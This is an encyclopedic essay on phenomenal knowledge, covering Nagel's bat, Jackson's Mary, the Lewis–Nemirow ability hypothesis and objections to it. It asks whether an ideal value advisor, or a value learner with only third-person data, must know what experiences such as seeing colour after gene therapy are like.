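# Phenomenal knowledge, the ability hypothesis and what an ideal value advisor must know

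## What it is like to have an experience, and why a value advisor might need to know

Phenomenal knowledge is knowledge of what an experience is like, such as seeing red, grieving, tasting Vegemite or bringing up a child. People normally get it by having the experience. Philosophers disagree about whether it is knowledge of a fact, an ability (chiefly the ability to imagine the experience), or acquaintance, which is direct awareness of the experience itself. The dispute belongs mostly to the philosophy of mind, where it bears on whether the world is entirely physical, but it also matters to ethics because people regularly have to judge how good or bad an experience would be for somebody when they have never had it themselves.

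Suppose a woman has complete achromatopsia, a rare inherited condition in which the cones of the retina do not work. She has seen only blurry greys all her life, and daylight dazzles her. A clinic invites her to join a gene therapy trial, in which surgeons would inject a virus beneath her retina to deliver a working copy of the faulty gene. The treatment might let her see some colour. She asks for advice from a vision scientist who knows the optics, the physiology and every trial result, but who has the same condition and has never seen a colour either.

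Knut Nordby was a real scientist who could not see colour. In *Vision in a Complete Achromat*, he wrote that he had a thorough knowledge of the physics of colour and the physiology of its receptors, but that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours". He left important colour choices to his wife and close friends, but he could judge other parts of his condition well. He thought the worst part was his hypersensitivity to light, and every achromat he had interviewed agreed.

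He would therefore make a good advisor on relief from dazzle. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia*, a review of trials up to June 2024, describes an early safety trial with 23 participants. Tests of colour vision showed a positive response in 6 of the 23, tests of light aversion in 11 of 20, and questionnaires on vision-related quality of life in 21 of 23. At least 15 people therefore reported a better quality of life without a measured improvement in colour vision, though people who have had eye surgery in the hope of seeing better may rate generously.

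In *Colour blindness, Isaacson and achromatopsia in Pingelap*, a 2011 Web of Stories recording, the neurologist Oliver Sacks recalled asking Nordby several times whether he would like to have colour vision. Nordby said no, because his brain had built a complete world without colour and he would find colour unintelligible and intrusive. When Sacks asked yet again, Nordby asked him whether he would like X-ray vision. This reply leaves open whether Nordby was making an informed judgement or turning down something he could not assess. Sacks also told of a painter who had lost his colour vision as an adult. At first the painter desperately wanted it back, but three or four years later he did not want it. He knew what seeing colour was like the whole time, so having had an experience evidently does not settle how much a person will value it.

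An advisor with ordinary sight would not clearly do better either. *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia* (McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues, 2023) describes four patients with achromatopsia who had received gene therapy in one eye. The patients reported no dramatic change, but red objects on dark backgrounds looked different to them, and they could detect a coloured stimulus only with the treated eye. According to *Restoring color vision with gene therapy* in Drug Discovery News, one patient told McKyton that red seemed to lie on a different level from the screen, "like a different dimension". People who have always seen colour may never have had that experience.

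### Nagel's bat

The colour-blind advisor seems to lack the phenomenal character of seeing colour, meaning how it feels to the one who sees it. Nagel (1974) made the usual phrase for this, "what it is like", famous in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, where he held that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. The phrase refers to how an experience is for the one having it, though Nagel noted that it can be misread as meaning what the experience resembles.

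Nagel chose bats because hardly anyone doubts that they have experiences, yet their senses are very unlike ours. Most bats navigate by sonar, using the echoes of their high-pitched shrieks to work out the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of objects. A zoologist can learn all of this and still have no idea how it feels. Someone may imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in the mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but that gives at most an idea of what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does. Beyond that, Nagel thought we can form only a schematic conception, in which bats feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust.

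Nagel thought that one person can say truly what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough for the speaker to take up the other's point of view, so he did not regard phenomenal character as private to a single individual. The difficulty of knowing what it is like to be a bat also arises between human beings (his example is a person deaf and blind from birth), and it comes in degrees. Blind people can detect nearby objects from the echoes of a tapping cane, and Nagel allowed that someone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine a bat's sonar. If he is right, an advisor's grasp of what a life is like weakens gradually as that life becomes less like the advisor's own.

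### Jackson's knowledge argument

Nagel's discussion leaves some doubt about whether the problem lies in the facts or only in the limits of human imagination. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, wanted an argument that did not depend on imagination. He was arguing against physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical.

Jackson began with Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups and always sorts them the same way, because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one. Scientists could learn everything about Fred's eyes, brain and behaviour without finding out what his extra colour is like. If surgeons then transplanted his optical system into other people, those people would say they finally knew what it was like. Jackson's better-known case is Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white television she learns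 every physical fact about colour vision, including which wavelengths stimulate the retina and how this leads people to say that the sky is blue. It seemed obvious to Jackson that she would learn something when she left the room and saw colour for the first time.

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, reduced the argument to two premises and a conclusion. Before her release Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people. She does not know everything there is to know about them, because she learns something about them on her release. So there are truths about people that the physicalist story leaves out. A longer version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* makes it easier to see where critics get off:

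1. Before she leaves the room, Mary has complete physical knowledge about human colour vision.
2. So she knows all the physical facts about human colour vision.
3. Before she leaves, she lacks some knowledge concerning facts about human colour vision.
4. So there are facts about human colour vision that she does not know.
5. So, from 2 and 4, some facts about human colour vision are not physical.

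A few philosophers reject the inference from 1 to 2. Torin Alter has pointed out that the argument works only if a person can learn every physical fact from lectures and books, and that nobody has established this.

Other critics reject premise 3. Daniel Dennett rejects it outright, arguing that we underestimate what complete physical knowledge would bring and that Mary would not be fooled if someone greeted her with a blue banana. In a survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022), 82% of respondents disagreed with him, answering that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. This cannot settle the matter, since Dennett's complaint is that people misjudge what knowing everything physical would be like. Others reject the premise more mildly, granting that Mary gains something important but denying that it is knowledge of facts. According to the ability hypothesis of David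 Lewis and Laurence Nemirow, she gains only abilities, such as the ability to imagine seeing red. According to Earl Conee, she gains only acquaintance.

Most physicalists accept premise 3 but resist the step to 4. They think Mary comes to know a fact she already knew, but in a new way. Suppose John is in Amsterdam and knows that John is in Amsterdam. However, he has forgotten that he is John and believes he is in Venice. When he finds out where he is, he gains knowledge but arguably learns no new fact about anyone's location. Dualists, who hold that some properties of experience are not physical, accept the whole argument.

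Jackson rejected physicalism until the late 1990s but now defends it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. His change of mind doesn't solve the advisor's problem. A physicalist who treats Mary's case like John's still grants that she lacked some knowledge in her room, and she might have needed that knowledge to give good advice.

Jackson was concerned with Mary's knowledge of other people. Everyone can agree that before her release she knew nothing of her own experience of red, because she had not had one. The trouble for physicalism, in Jackson's words, is that she will realise "how impoverished her conception of the mental life of others has been". An advisor needs this kind of knowledge, and seeing colours may not be enough to supply it. Martine Nida-Rümelin imagined Marianna, who moves from a black-and-white room to one with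 abstract paintings and arbitrarily coloured furniture. Marianna now knows, in a sense, what it is like to see blue, but she cannot tell which of her new experiences other people have when they look at a clear sky. An advisor in her position would know how several experiences feel, but not which of them a given choice would bring.

### Three kinds of knowledge and two conditions

The replies to Jackson draw on a common textbook division of knowledge into three kinds. *Knowing that* is knowledge that something is the case, for instance that ripe tomatoes reflect long wavelengths. *Knowing how*, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, is an ability according to philosophers who follow Gilbert Ryle. *Acquaintance*, a notion from Bertrand Russell, is direct awareness of a thing, and its defenders hold that it reduces to neither of the others. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenge this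 division by arguing that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that.

Where does knowing what it is like belong? Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, approaches the puzzle through two conditions, each of which looks right when taken alone:

- **The experience condition:** a person knows what it is like to do or undergo something only if that person has had the experience.
- **The answer condition:** a person knows what it is like to do or undergo something only if that person knows an answer to the question "What is it like?"

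The experience condition generalizes the intuition people have about Mary, which they also express when they tell a friend that you don't know what it's like until it happens to you. Grammar supports the answer condition. Someone who knows where Bill is knows an answer to the question "Where is Bill?", and someone who knows why he left knows an answer to "Why did he leave?" It would be odd if someone could know what an experience is like without knowing an answer to "What is it like?"

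The answer condition and the experience condition are consistent, but they support different accounts of knowing what an experience is like. A person can know that an answer to a question is true, so the answer condition suggests that this knowledge is knowledge of facts. But knowing a fact does not usually require any encounter with the thing known. Cath remarks that he knows that houses are overpriced without ever having had an overpriced house. People can also readily pass on knowledge of facts, whereas a traveller back from the pyramids cannot pass on the experience of visiting them. So if the experience condition holds, knowing what an experience is like seems more like acquaintance or ability.

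Some people seem to have a correct answer to the question of what an experience is like and still not know what it is like. Hannah, who has never ridden a bicycle, watches a cyclist go past and thinks, correctly, that riding feels *that* way, meaning however it feels to the cyclist. Michael Tye imagines giving Mary, still in her room, a "cerebroscope", a device that shows her the exact brain state of someone seeing red. If physicalists are right that this state is what seeing red is like, Mary can point to the image and think, correctly, that seeing red feels *that* way. Yet few people would say that Hannah knows what it is like to ride a bicycle, or that Mary knows what it is like to see red.

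Cath doesn't think the problem can be solved by saying that "knows what it is like" is ambiguous between knowing an experience and knowing an answer to a question, with each condition applying to a different sense. On seeing her first tomato, Mary could say that she had always wondered what red was like and now she knew. People wonder about questions, so Mary seems to have gained an answer, and to have needed the experience to get it. Cath himself thinks she knows a fact in a special way.

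The advisor to the woman weighing gene therapy can phone a few patients and ask them about colour if any correct answer will do. But if he must have had the experience himself, the calls won't be enough, because he will learn what patients say about colour without knowing what it is like to see it.

### The ideal advisor and the value learner

In moral philosophy, an ideal advisor is a fully informed and rational version of a person, whose wishes for the actual person fix, or reveal, that person's good. On a full-information theory, what is good for you is what you would want for yourself as you actually are, if you were fully informed. If the advisor's wishes only reveal what is good for the woman with achromatopsia, an advisor who does not know what colour is like may be wrong about it. If the wishes fix her good, then either being fully informed includes knowing what colour is like, or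 her good depends on the wishes of someone who has never had the experience she is deciding about.

A value learner is a system that infers what people value, or would value, from data about them. Suppose that it has only third-person data, which an observer can collect without living those people's lives: behaviour, reports, ratings and brain measurements. For the gene therapy, it would have the patients' response times, questionnaires, scans and every word they said about red. Herbert Feigl imagined something close to this in 1958 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His Martian can predict everything that human beings do and say at a commemoration of the armistice, but has no sentiments of compassion or piety. Feigl concluded that it would lack the imagery and empathy that depend on direct acquaintance with such feelings. A value learner in the Martian's position might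 still predict which patients will be glad of the treatment in a year's time, and it is not obvious what else it would need to give good advice.

Mary's case does not settle whether someone who lacks phenomenal knowledge lacks an evaluative fact, an ability, or nothing that matters to the advice, because knowing how an experience feels may be different from knowing how good or bad it is. Perhaps the value of seeing colour lies in how it looks, so that anyone who does not know how it looks is missing a fact about its value. Perhaps the colour-blind scientist has all the facts but cannot do something that advisors need to do, such as imagine the woman's life after the operation and compare it with her life now. Or perhaps he no more needs to have seen red than a heart surgeon needs to have had a heart attack, because what patients say and choose already provides all the information relevant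 to her decision.

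## The ability hypothesis of Lewis and Nemirow

According to the ability hypothesis, knowing what an experience is like means having certain abilities, chiefly the ability to imagine the experience, and doesn't require knowing any further fact about it. If this is right, the colour-blind scientist who advises on gene therapy may already have all the information there is about seeing colour and lack only these abilities, just as someone can know everything about whistling and be unable to whistle.

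### From Nemirow to Lewis

The ability hypothesis predates the Mary thought experiment. Laurence Nemirow defended it in his 1979 doctoral dissertation and again in a 1980 review of *Mortal Questions*, the book in which Nagel reprinted his essay on bats. Nagel had argued that some facts are accessible only from a particular point of view. Nemirow proposed that understanding an experience means being able to put oneself, at will, into a state that represents it. A person understands seeing red, for example, if she can visualise red at will. On his account, taking up someone else's point of view means using this ability. So when Nagel's zoologist fails to imagine a bat's sonar, he lacks an ability but need not have missed any fact about bats. By 1990 Nemirow had equated knowing what an experience is like with "knowing how to imagine having the experience", a line that Cath quotes.

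David Lewis took up the idea and credited Nemirow with it. He gave a talk on it in Melbourne in July 1981, the year before Jackson published the story of Mary, and later developed the talk into *What Experience Teaches* (1988). Before that, he published a shorter statement as a postscript to his paper "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" in *Philosophical Papers* (1983).

Lewis's list of abilities changed slightly between 1983 and 1988. In 1983 he listed recognising the experience, imagining it, and predicting one's own behaviour by means of imaginative experiments. In 1988 he listed remembering, imagining and recognising, with prediction as one of the uses of imagination. Nemirow required only imagining. So a woman who can imagine the taste of Vegemite but fails to recognise it in a sandwich knows what it is like by Nemirow's standard, but lacks part of what Lewis required.

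In *Mary's Powers of Imagination*, Kind treats Lewis's three abilities as the standard version of the ability hypothesis. She also reports that Jackson adopted the hypothesis after he gave up the knowledge argument. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, though, because his main reasons for giving up the argument came from representationalism (roughly, the view that how an experience feels depends on what it represents).

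### Why Lewis turned to abilities

Lewis was a materialist (used here to mean the same as "physicalist"), and he thought that pain is whatever inner state plays a certain causal role. Injuries typically cause this state, and it typically makes people wince, complain and believe they are in pain. In the postscript he argues with an imaginary "friend of phenomenal qualia", who complains that such a theory leaves out how pain feels.

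At first Lewis agrees with nearly everything the friend says. He accepts that pain is a feeling, that people are aware of it, and that they recognise it when it comes back, but he holds that all of this belongs to the causal role. They begin to disagree when the friend raises the example of Vegemite, a yeast-based spread. The friend says that people who have never tasted Vegemite do not know what it is like, and that no amount of physics or physiology will teach them, though one taste will. The friend concludes that the taster gains a sort of information that materialists have overlooked, which Lewis calls *phenomenal information*.

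Lewis concluded that someone who tastes Vegemite comes to know what it is like without gaining any information, because he rejected the two alternatives. He thought a materialist could not admit that there is phenomenal information, because that "would be defeat". He also thought no one could credibly claim that lessons would teach a person the taste, though Dennett's view of Mary comes close to this. Lewis accepted that there is a state of knowing what it's like, and that Vegemite has a special power to produce it, but he thought that a person in this state has gained only new abilities.

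### Information as the ruling out of possibilities

This answer depends on what Lewis meant by information. On his account, to gain information is to rule out possibilities that were open before. Suppose Ruth has never tasted Vegemite and does not know whether it contains salt or whether it contains barley. She has four possibilities open to her, and reading the label can rule out three. If W is the set of possibilities open to her, and p is the set of possibilities in which the label is correct, reading it takes her from W to the overlap of W and p. She has gained information only if the overlap is smaller than W.

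Suppose Ruth reads everything science could tell her about Vegemite, tongues and brains, including her own, until she has ruled out every physical possibility except one. A defender of qualia thinks this possibility is really two or more. In V1 Vegemite tastes one way to her and in V2 it tastes another way, though the two are physically identical. On this view, she finds out which is actual by tasting one spoonful. Stoljar's *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* presents this *hypothesis of phenomenal information* as a claim about a special kind of fact, one that the physical facts do not settle and that, remote cases aside, nobody can know without having the experience.

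Lewis took materialism to be true of our world only if any world that matches ours physically, and has no properties foreign to ours, matches it in every other way. V1 and V2 match physically but differ in taste, so if both are possible, materialism in Lewis's sense is false.

Many physicalists would say that V1 and V2 both seem possible to Ruth although one of them is impossible. On their view, she learns an old fact in a new way when she tastes Vegemite. Lewis could not say this because, as Stoljar explains, he thought that if materialism is true, anyone with a complete physical description of the world could in principle work out every psychological truth from it by reasoning alone. With all her reading and enough time to think, Ruth would have no possibilities left to rule out. Lewis therefore needed the ability hypothesis more than most physicalists do, and those who doubt his claim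 about reasoning need it less.

Lewis's account of knowledge also caused him some trouble. In 1996 he proposed that a person knows something if it holds in every possibility that her evidence has not eliminated, where her evidence consists of her perceptual experiences and memories. Schwarz, in *Lewis on knowing one's evidence*, points out that everyone would then trivially know which perceptual experiences they are having. But Lewis also thought that experiences are brain states. A child tasting Vegemite seems to have eliminated every possibility in which she is not in that brain state, so she should know which brain state it is, but she doesn't. Stoljar suggests on Lewis's behalf that her evidence eliminates only the possibilities in which she has no experience with the same causal role, and some other physical state could play that role. This fits Lewis's theory of what an experience is,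 and it avoids implying that anyone who tastes Vegemite discovers the hidden nature of the experience.

### Two arguments against phenomenal information

Besides defending materialism, Lewis argued that phenomenal information would be a very odd thing to believe in, even for a non-materialist. Jackson took Mary's ignorance to show that her lessons left out something non-physical. In his first argument, Lewis supposes that dualists are right and that scientists develop a complete science of the mind's non-physical properties and laws. Mary learns all of it from her black-and-white television, but she still does not know what it is like to see red.

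So the lessons would have been useless to her even if their content had not been physical. If she lacks information, it must be information that no lesson could contain, which is a much stranger idea than that the mind has a non-physical part. Lewis thought it more reasonable to conclude that she lacks something other than information, since nobody is surprised when lessons fail to produce an ability.

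Jackson had already answered a similar objection from Paul Churchland in 1986. He thought Mary could plausibly get the full story from black-and-white lectures if physicalism were true, but not if dualism were true. A dualist can hold that lectures leave out exactly the facts about how experiences feel. This is consistent, but the dualist has to explain why these facts, unlike all others, cannot be taught in a lecture. The ability hypothesis does not need such facts to explain why the lectures fail.

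The second argument is that the supposed extra facts would make no difference to what anyone does or says. V1 and V2 are physically alike, so Ruth's tongue and lips move in the same way in both. She tastes the Vegemite, pulls a face, announces that she now knows what it is like, and perhaps writes an article about the information she has gained. The difference between V1 and V2 therefore cannot explain anything she does or says.

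A dualist might reply that the taste does affect what Ruth does, because the taste in V1 causes her to pull a face and the different taste in V2 would cause her to pull the same face. But exchanging one taste for the other still changes nothing she does, and she would have told people the same things about Vegemite if it had tasted different. In 1982 Jackson accepted that such qualities are "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have no physical effects, and he used the word in the title of his paper. The argument will not persuade someone who is willing to accept this. But it does show that belief in phenomenal information weakens some of its own support, because people's own reports of how things taste are among the main reasons for holding it.

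Lewis granted that Mary's story can be told as one about gaining new information or one about gaining new abilities. He regarded the first version as a "gratuitous metaphysical gloss". Stoljar considers this claim a weak point, since many people with no interest in metaphysics find the story gripping.

### Ruth before and after tasting Vegemite

The table compares what Ruth can do after reading everything with what she can do after also eating a spoonful of Vegemite. It assumes that before the spoonful she had never eaten anything much like Vegemite.

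| Task | Before tasting | After tasting |
|---|---|---|
| Say what Vegemite contains and how it affects the tongue and brain | Yes | Yes, but no better than before |
| Remember tasting it | No | Yes |
| Imagine tasting it | No | Yes, very likely even after she has forgotten the occasion |
| Recognise it on toast without seeing the jar | Only by working it out, for instance from a chemical test | Yes, by its taste |
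| Imagine the taste of Vegemite ice cream | No | Quite possibly |
| Predict whether she would want a second helping of the ice cream | Only by calculating from what she knows about her brain and habits | Yes, by imagining it |

By recognising the taste, Ruth can get ordinary information, such as that there is Vegemite in her sandwich. Lewis described recognition as an ability to gain information when given other information. If she tastes an unlabelled spread and a friend later tells her it was Vegemite, she can put the name to her memory of the taste and recognise it by name next time. Good eyesight similarly lets someone find out what is in a room, but it is not itself information about the room.

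In 1983 Lewis emphasized prediction, saying that people who know the taste of Vegemite can "easily and reliably" tell in advance whether they would take more Vegemite ice cream. Ruth could have made that prediction before she tasted anything, since she had a complete description of her own brain. Her prediction might even have been more accurate than one based on imagination, because people who imagine a second helping sometimes get it wrong. Tasting Vegemite gave her a quick way of predicting that requires no neuroscience. An advisor who has enough data but cannot imagine the experience might likewise predict very well what a client will ask for, although Lewis's own theory of value also calls for vivid imagining.

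### Why lessons do not give people abilities

Lewis thought there was nothing mysterious about an ability that people cannot get from lessons. He gives everyday examples in the extract from *What Experience Teaches* in Frankish's *Consciousness* (2005). If you can't wiggle your ears, no amount of information will help. Information can help you use chopsticks up to a point, for example if you have been holding one in each hand, but after that you have to practise. Someone might memorise an exact geometrical description of a C-38, an Australian steam locomotive, and still fail to recognise one, while someone else might recognise a C-38 at once but be unable to write the description.

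The locomotive example is the closest of these to the Vegemite example. The person with the geometrical description has already ruled out every other shape the locomotive could have, so they have nothing more to learn about its shape. Yet the trainspotter knows something this person doesn't, in an ordinary sense of "know".

Not every ability counts as knowledge. Lewis mentions strength and sufficient funds, which enable people to do things without knowing anything. Other abilities, such as opening a combination lock, depend on information alone. Playing the violin is different from both, because a music student who has all the information still has to practise, yet we say that a violinist knows how to play. Lewis classed knowing what an experience is like with playing the violin. He relied on Ryle's view of knowing how, which Stanley and Williamson reject.

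Lewis denied that there is phenomenal information, so he needed to explain why so many people think that Mary gains some. His explanation was that people usually gain information and abilities together. Someone who learns to drive, for example, learns facts about gears as well as how to change them, and we use one word for the combination. It is then natural to use the same word when somebody gains only an ability, and to suppose that she has gained some information too. Lewis preferred this explanation to the answer that people confuse two meanings of "know", which he thought feeble.

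This explains why people say that Mary *knows* something new, but it hardly explains why they feel so sure that she has discovered something about the nature of red. People who learn to wiggle their ears do not feel that they have discovered a deep truth about ears. Stoljar finds a better explanation in a 1995 paper, where Lewis suggested that, according to common sense, anyone who has an experience thereby knows its essence, that is, exactly what it is, and can imagine and recognise the experience *because* they know its essence. Lewis thought that materialists should give up the claim about essences and keep the abilities. If he was right about common sense, Mary's story will seem to be about a hidden fact even to people who have never read any philosophy, though this does not show that common sense is mistaken.

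### The pattern-recognising machine

Lewis ended his postscript by describing a machine that combines two devices, as a clock radio does. The first is a data bank that stores what people tell it, reasons with that information and answers questions. The second is a pattern recogniser that makes a template from each pattern it receives and then applies that template to later patterns.

Suppose the engineers give the data bank a complete description of a pattern that the machine has never been shown. The machine can now answer any question about the pattern, including how many lines it has, at what angles they cross, and how it differs from any other pattern. The engineers then show the machine the pattern itself and ask whether it has seen that pattern before. The recogniser finds no match because it has no template for the pattern. It then makes one, and will pick out the pattern every time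 from then on.

According to Lewis, the machine lacked an ability before it encountered the pattern. It already had the information, because the description in its data bank was complete and ruled out every alternative. It would have had the ability too if the engineers had enabled it to make templates from stored descriptions, but a machine with a data bank and a pattern recogniser need not have that further faculty. Lewis concluded modestly that people "might be rather like that."

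Lewis's example shows that a thinker could have complete information and still have to wait for experience, even though nothing about the thinker or the pattern is non-physical. That is all he needed to answer Jackson. The example does not show that human beings work this way, or that there is nothing more to tasting Vegemite than making a template. A defender of qualia will point out that there is presumably nothing it is like for the machine to encounter a pattern.

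Lewis added, in brackets, that the machine "lacks information in usable form". This is slightly at odds with his claim that it lacks no information. A list of the brightness of every point in a photograph contains the same information as the photograph, but you could not use the list to find your aunt at the airport. Is someone who turns the list back into a picture learning something? Schwarz discusses a similar change in mathematics and metaphysics, where people seem to make progress merely by thinking. He suggests that they convert information they already have into a format that suits a certain task, and he is willing to call this "quasi-epistemic progress". If Mary's progress is of this kind, it is harder to distinguish the ability hypothesis from the view that she learns an old fact in a new way, though Lewis would still insist that she has not ruled out any possibilities.

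### Experience is the usual teacher, but not the only possible one

If knowing what Vegemite tastes like is a matter of having certain abilities, it should not matter how a person got them. Lewis accepted this, writing that people cannot gain these abilities without tasting Vegemite "unless by super-neurosurgery, or by magic". In the postscript he had already made an exception for "counterfeit traces" of the experience, produced artificially.

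Ruth's case illustrates his reason. What she can imagine depends on the present condition of her brain. Tasting Vegemite is one way of getting her brain into the right condition, and it may be the only practical way for human beings as they are. But if a surgeon could rearrange her neurons exactly as a spoonful would have, she would wake up able to imagine and recognise the taste, and so would know what it is like without ever having tasted it.

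She could not remember tasting it, because she never did, but she could seem to remember. When Cath describes Lewis's view of such cases, he mentions the abilities to imagine and recognise but leaves out remembering. Lewis's list is probably best read as describing what people normally gain from an experience, with imagining and recognising as the essential part.

Lewis would therefore reject the experience condition, on which nobody can know what an experience is like without having had it. He could still accept a version restricted to normal circumstances, and Cath thinks this would let him explain why the condition seems so obvious. Even the restricted version may be too strong. Lewis thought that someone who had tasted Vegemite might become able to imagine Vegemite ice cream without ever having eaten it. If she can also recognise it, she knows what it is like, and she needed no surgery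 or magic to learn this. On this view, an advisor who has not lived a client's life lacks some abilities, and whether he can acquire them another way depends on how human brains happen to work.

### What else Mary may learn

Lewis wrote that knowing what an experience is like "isn't knowing-that. It's knowing-how." Many readers have taken him to mean that Mary learns no facts of any kind when she leaves her room. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* argues that this is a misreading. Lewis most probably used "information" to mean the ruling out of possible worlds, or complete ways the world might be, and he was happy to allow that Mary gains knowledge that rules out none of them.

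Some of what Mary learns on her release is about herself and the present moment. She comes to know that she is seeing colours *now*, which she could not have known earlier because it was not true. While looking at a tomato, she can also think that *this* experience is an experience of red, and wonder whether other people have *this* one when they look at tomatoes. The forgetful John gained knowledge of this kind when he found out that he was in Amsterdam. Lewis denied only that knowing what an experience is like consists in such knowledge, because he thought a person could know what it is like without it. For example, a woman who tasted Vegemite as a child can still call up the taste when there is none nearby and she has forgotten when she ate it.

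Mary may also gain new *phenomenal concepts*, which are concepts of experiences in terms of how they feel. Lewis found it plausible that she acquires something like this, a new word in the language in which she thinks, if people think in a language. With it she can form new thoughts, but he did not believe that this alone could explain her progress. People who learn Russian presumably acquire new mental words too, and nobody supposes that there are facts only Russian speakers can know. Physicalists who think that Mary learns an old fact in a new way reply that we can translate Russian into English but cannot translate phenomenal concepts into the vocabulary of physics.

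In a later paper, "Reduction of Mind", Lewis listed several accounts of what happens to Mary: she gains abilities, she becomes acquainted with something, she gains new means of representing it in thought, or she has simply now seen colour. He wrote that "these suggestions need not be taken as rival alternatives". He did not mind whether people called any of this new knowledge, as long as they did not mean that she had ruled out a possible world.

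Schwarz's correction is at odds with some careful summaries of the view. Cath, for instance, attributes to Lewis and Nemirow the claim that knowing what it is like does not involve any knowing-that. The two are closer than they look, because Cath is describing what Lewis thought this knowledge *is*, while Schwarz is describing what Lewis allowed Mary to learn at the same time. Lewis's words "it isn't knowing-that" support Cath's description. On both accounts, Ruth might truly say after tasting Vegemite that she now knows that it tastes like *this*, but Lewis would deny that this knowledge is what makes it true that she knows what Vegemite is like.

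Stoljar has another reason to think that Lewis was not interested in such answers. Lewis said in a footnote that in "knows what experience E is like", the words "what experience E is like" stand for E itself. So he seems to have been concerned with knowing an experience, as one knows a tune or a city, rather than knowing the answer to a question. He even thought that Mary in her room could answer the question of what type of experience she would have on first seeing red.

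As Schwarz says, finding a truth that Mary could not think or state before her release is therefore not enough to refute Lewis. A dualist critic can argue that she does rule out a possibility when she is released, but a physicalist cannot. Physicalist critics have to show instead that someone can have the abilities without the knowledge, or the knowledge without the abilities, and Earl Conee and Michael Tye have both looked for such people.

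## Objections to the ability hypothesis and its repairs

Conee's proposed counterexample is a version of Mary who cannot visualise anything because of a cognitive defect. She leaves her room and looks attentively at a ripe tomato. Conee thinks that while she is looking, she knows what it is like to see red, although she cannot ever imagine seeing it. If he is right, Nemirow was wrong to equate knowing what an experience is like with knowing how to imagine it. Lewis was wrong too, if he meant that knowing what an experience is like requires every ability on his list.

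### Knowledge without the abilities

In a 2007 reply to his critics, Nemirow distrusted "radical hypothetical alterations" to Mary's mind because they may have unintended consequences. Qiu (2020), in *A Narcissism of Small Differences*, quotes the phrase with approval. Nanay (2009), in *Imagining, Recognizing and Discriminating*, had similar doubts. He took the ability hypothesis to be about actual human beings, and he noted Peter Strawson's argument that people need imagination to perceive at all. He did not find the best-known reports of patients who could see but not visualise conclusive.

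Aphantasia makes Conee's case look less far-fetched. People with this condition can see but report that they cannot form visual images at will. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like and the Three "Rs"*, describes a woman with aphantasia who cannot form a good image of her mother's face but recognises her mother when they meet. Cath thinks the woman knows what it is like to see that face even when her mother is away, since the sight of it will not surprise her. People with aphantasia tend to have some trouble recognising objects, but Cath, citing Monzel and colleagues (2023), adds that the condition does not seem strongly linked to face blindness, so such a person could well exist.

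Conee's objection is a problem for Nemirow's account, because Nemirow required people to be able to visualise red at will. Lewis can still appeal to recognition. Nanay also allowed for people who have visual images but cannot call them up at will, and thought they could still tell one image from another. Conee's objection therefore requires someone who has no visual imagery at all. A person who says she cannot picture things on request may not qualify, because she may still see them in dreams.

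Being able to recognise an experience does not always seem enough to know what it is like, though. The philosopher Barbara Montero writes that she remembers labour pains hurting but cannot remember what they felt like. She grants that people can recognise a pain when it returns, but denies that they know what it is like in between. She suggests that hunger may work the same way. Cath finds this hard to accept, since someone who has just had lunch surely knows what it is like to be hungry. He suspects that people's verdicts depend on which ability they have in mind, and that no single ability on Lewis's list is necessary in every context. A mother who would recognise labour pain but cannot call it to mind might tell her midwife that she knows what labour is like, then tell a friend deciding about pain relief that she can't really remember.

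Tye's objection applies even to people without a defect. Suppose Mary looks at a rose of a very specific shade, red17. She cannot remember so fine a shade, so once she looks away she can neither imagine it nor tell it from red15 or red19. Yet while she is looking at the rose, she surely knows what it is like to see red17. Coleman (2009), in *Why the Ability Hypothesis Is Best Forgotten*, opposes the ability hypothesis but thinks this objection fails. A defender can say that Mary has the abilities while she looks at the rose and loses both the abilities and the knowledge right after.

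In a reply that Qiu quotes, Nemirow asked what Mary can do while she is looking at the rose. If she could not tell it from samples of red16 and red18 placed beside it, we would hesitate to say that she knows what red17 looks like. At most she would know what a slightly broader band of reds looks like. This seems right, but it replaces the ability Lewis required, recognising a colour when she sees it again, with the ability to tell apart two samples that are both in view.

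Lewis also listed remembering, and his critics are right to object. *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument* (Raymont 1999) points out that a person who sees a shade for the first time knows at once what it is like to see it, though she has no earlier experience of it to remember. By 1995 Lewis mentioned only recognition and imagination. *The Ability Hypothesis* (Zakeri and Ghasemi 2016) defends Lewis against another of Raymont's criticisms but concedes this one.

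Nanay thinks the ability hypothesis must drop recognition as well. Some people who lost their sight late in life can still picture red and say they know what it is like to see it, but being blind they cannot recognise anything as red. One could reply that they would recognise red if they saw it. Nanay answers that if this is enough to have the ability, Mary had it all along, since she too could have recognised red in her room if she had had the skills she has now. But a blind woman whose sight was restored would not have to be taught what red looks like, whereas Mary's eyes already work and an unlabelled red patch would still have puzzled her, at least if Dennett is wrong about her. The blind woman seems to have kept the skill and lost only the chance to use it.

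### Abilities without the knowledge

Conee's other character, Martha, is very good at visualising unfamiliar shades that lie between familiar ones. She has seen burgundy and fire-engine red but never cherry red. When someone tells her that cherry red lies between the two, she becomes able to imagine it. Conee thinks that until she does imagine it, she does not know what it is like to see cherry red. Raymont tells a similar story about Sally, who learns in a shop that a third mauve wallpaper has a shade between those of the two samples on the counter, but never pictures it.

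A defender might reply that Martha can imagine cherry red only after doing something else, just as a short person can touch a basketball net only after climbing on a chair. Raymont answers that Martha needs no prior step, because filling in the shade between burgundy and fire-engine red is already imagining cherry red. Nemirow cannot easily disagree, because in 1990 he listed filling in a shade between similar colours as one of the normal ways of visualising a colour.

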